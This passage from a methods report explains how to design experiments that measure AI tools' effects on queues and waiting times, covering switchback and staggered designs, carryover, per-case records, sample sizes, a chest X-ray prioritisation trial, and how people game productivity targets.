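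The main difficulty is *carryover*, when one block affects the next. If Ana and Ben's queue continued from one day to the next, it would take roughly three or four working days to grow back to its usual length after AI was switched off. A day without AI that followed a day with it would start with a short queue, so work without AI would look better than it is and the study would understate the effect. Longer blocks reduce this error. Single-day blocks are enough for a phone line that clears its queue every evening.

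The tool's effects can also carry over into periods without it. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied kept some of their gains when the AI went down, so an "off" week doesn't show how people would work if they had never had the tool. And an error made in an "on" week may be repaired in an "off" week, where the repair would count against the manual work.

Longer blocks mean fewer of them, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on how many times the experimenter assigns the treatment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds that discarding the start of each block, a common remedy for carryover, leaves even less data to compare. For example, if AI is on for three weeks out of six, there are only 20 ways to choose those three weeks. Even if they had the three shortest waits, chance alone would produce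 that result one time in 20, however many customers called.

Li and colleagues show that researchers can learn more from the same data by using queueing theory than by subtracting the "off" average from the "on" average. For instance, researchers can work out how many customers a server handles from the share of time it is idle. The paper's model varies the price customers pay and keeps the speed of service fixed, so a study of AI would have to adapt the formulas.

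A British trial of software that reads chest X-rays used time blocks, though the software was image recognition, not generative AI. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomised weekdays at five English hospital organisations. On "on" days the software flagged suspicious X-rays for immediate reading. Radiologists could also see its findings on "off" days, so the trial tested only the change in reading order. Over 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.

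Part of those 13 hours may come from delaying other patients' reports. X-rays from an "off" day typically waited two days for a report, so flagged X-rays from the next "on" day could overtake them. This would have made the "off" days slower than they would be in a hospital without the software. That bias makes the software look better, so it does not weaken the trial's main result, that patients got their scans and diagnoses no sooner.

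### Rolling it out site by site

In a staggered rollout, such as a stepped-wedge trial, people keep the tool once they get it, so there are no later "off" periods for its effects to carry over into. The University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics chose this design for an AI scribe because they could not practically introduce it to everyone at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

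If an organisation gives everyone a tool at once, it can't separate the tool's effect from whatever else changed that month. The company's doubling target reached every developer on the same day, so He and colleagues did not estimate its direct effect and instead used the different dates on which individual developers took up AI. That helps with measuring developers' output, but the developers shared reviewers. To measure waiting time, adoption has to be staggered between groups with separate queues, as it was between the firms in Chen and Stratton's data.

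In a staggered rollout, the last sites wait months for a tool that may help them, and once they have it, no comparison group remains. Errors that take six months to surface will barely show up in a six-month rollout. The tool may also improve during the rollout, so that early sites start with an older model than late ones.

### What to record

All these designs need a record of each case, not just averages per worker. Bartolucci and Vivo call for recording time stamps, reviewers' effort, error flags and links to rework for every task.

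| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| When the request arrived | Lead time starts here, not when someone opens the file |
| When each person started and stopped work | Separates waiting time from task time |
| When the case closed, or that it is still open | Leaving out open cases hides the slowest ones |
| Which earlier case a repair, complaint or repeat contact belongs to | Charges rework to the method that caused it |

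A study needs to define its measures carefully. DORA's "lead time for changes", for example, runs from first commit to merge, so it leaves out any wait before coding starts.

Percentiles matter because an average can stay the same while some people wait less and others wait longer. Suppose nine claims close in two days and a tenth takes 30, for an average of 4.8 days. With AI, nine close in one day and the tenth takes 39. The average is still 4.8 days. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), a study of 33,228 pull requests, recommends tracking the 90th percentile separately from the median and treating a long tail as a sign of too little review capacity.

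Customers also care about how much waiting times vary. In the experiments in *Chasing Tails* (2026), the amount of money at which participants switched options rose with the average wait. In most comparisons, it also rose when waits were more uneven but had the same average, though slight unevenness made little difference in some versions.

A study also needs to follow the work all the way to the customer. Woznitza and colleagues would have reported a success if they had stopped at the radiology department. They followed patients further and found that the median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days with or without sorting. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference well within chance. They suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to read flagged X-rays at once and arrange the next tests. In their earlier study, staff read X-rays immediately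 and sent patients straight for a same-day scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

A study's boundary can be too wide, though. Many of the trial's patients had a CT scan months later for unrelated reasons, so the median time to a scan was longer than the time to a diagnosis. Among scans done within 14 days, the median time was eight days in both groups.

A study should also report how busy the staff were. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) examines trials in which patients sometimes need help from a limited number of staff, such as a call after they stop taking their medicine. If the researchers enrol more patients without hiring more staff, the calls come later and help less, so beyond some point a bigger trial is less likely to detect a benefit. Similarly, a trial of an AI tool in a quiet month could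 find almost no change in waiting times, even if the same tool would cut waits by hours in a busy month.

### How many cases

The unevenness of task times determines how many cases a study needs. To know an average to within 5%, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × c² / 0.05²

For manual tasks in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, c² is 0.10 and the formula gives about 150 cases. For AI-assisted tasks, c² is 1.25 and the formula gives about 1,900. A pilot with 150 cases of each kind would measure the manual average well, but the AI average only to within about 18%, which is more than the 15% saving it is meant to detect. By our calculation, a study needs about 350 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that saving.

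A study needs more cases to measure the spread than to measure the average. Using the distribution of repair times that Bartolucci and Vivo simulated, we estimate that measuring c² for AI-assisted work to within 5% takes about 5,000 cases. Each case must also be followed for long enough that any repair would have come back. If manual work is as uneven as calls to the Israeli bank, with a c² of about 1.5, measuring even the manual average to the same precision takes about 2,300 cases.

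These numbers apply to task times, which are roughly independent of one another. Waiting times are correlated, because customers who call on the same bad afternoon all wait a long time. When a study measures waits, the number of separate queues or time blocks therefore matters more than the number of customers.

Rare outcomes raise the required sample size further. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that they needed 265 cancer patients in each group to detect a ten-day improvement, which meant about 100,000 X-rays because only about 0.6% of the patients X-rayed have lung cancer. They ended up with 558 cancers, but the result is still compatible with diagnosis times from 17% shorter to 16% longer. That range should probably be slightly wider, because they randomised days but analysed patients as if each were independent.

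### When the measure becomes a target

A good measure can become unreliable once people's pay or standing depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Pull requests per engineer is a reasonable measure of output as long as engineers open them only when they have finished something. Once it is a target, engineers can split one change into three, submit trivial fixes or approve each other's work without reading it.

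He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting pull requests at the company that set out to double its pull request count. But a target can distort work without anyone cheating. Reviewing a colleague's change doesn't raise a developer's own count, so a developer under pressure has a reason to write another change first, which makes the colleague wait longer. Pull requests at that company waited longer for review, though higher volume alone could explain the delay.

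Targets for AI use are even further removed from what reaches the customer. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", in which employees inflate their AI use to look productive (tokens are the units of text that models process). Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that the company then revised its guidelines for software engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, the guidelines make AI central to software development but state that usage is not the goal.

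Pay schemes can also affect an experiment's results. In the second Taobao experiment, Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a quality bonus, but for chats that the AI could handle, it appears to have based pay only on the number of chats. Customers rated those chats much lower when the AI agent was in use. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to workers making less effort when they took over already angry customers from the AI. The missing bonus may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

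Offices can also game waiting time when it is a target. An office can end the recorded wait with an automatic reply, or close a claim early and open a new one for the remaining work. Researchers can address the first problem by counting only replies from people, and detect the second by linking related cases. It also helps to evaluate the experiment using records that don't affect anyone's bonus.
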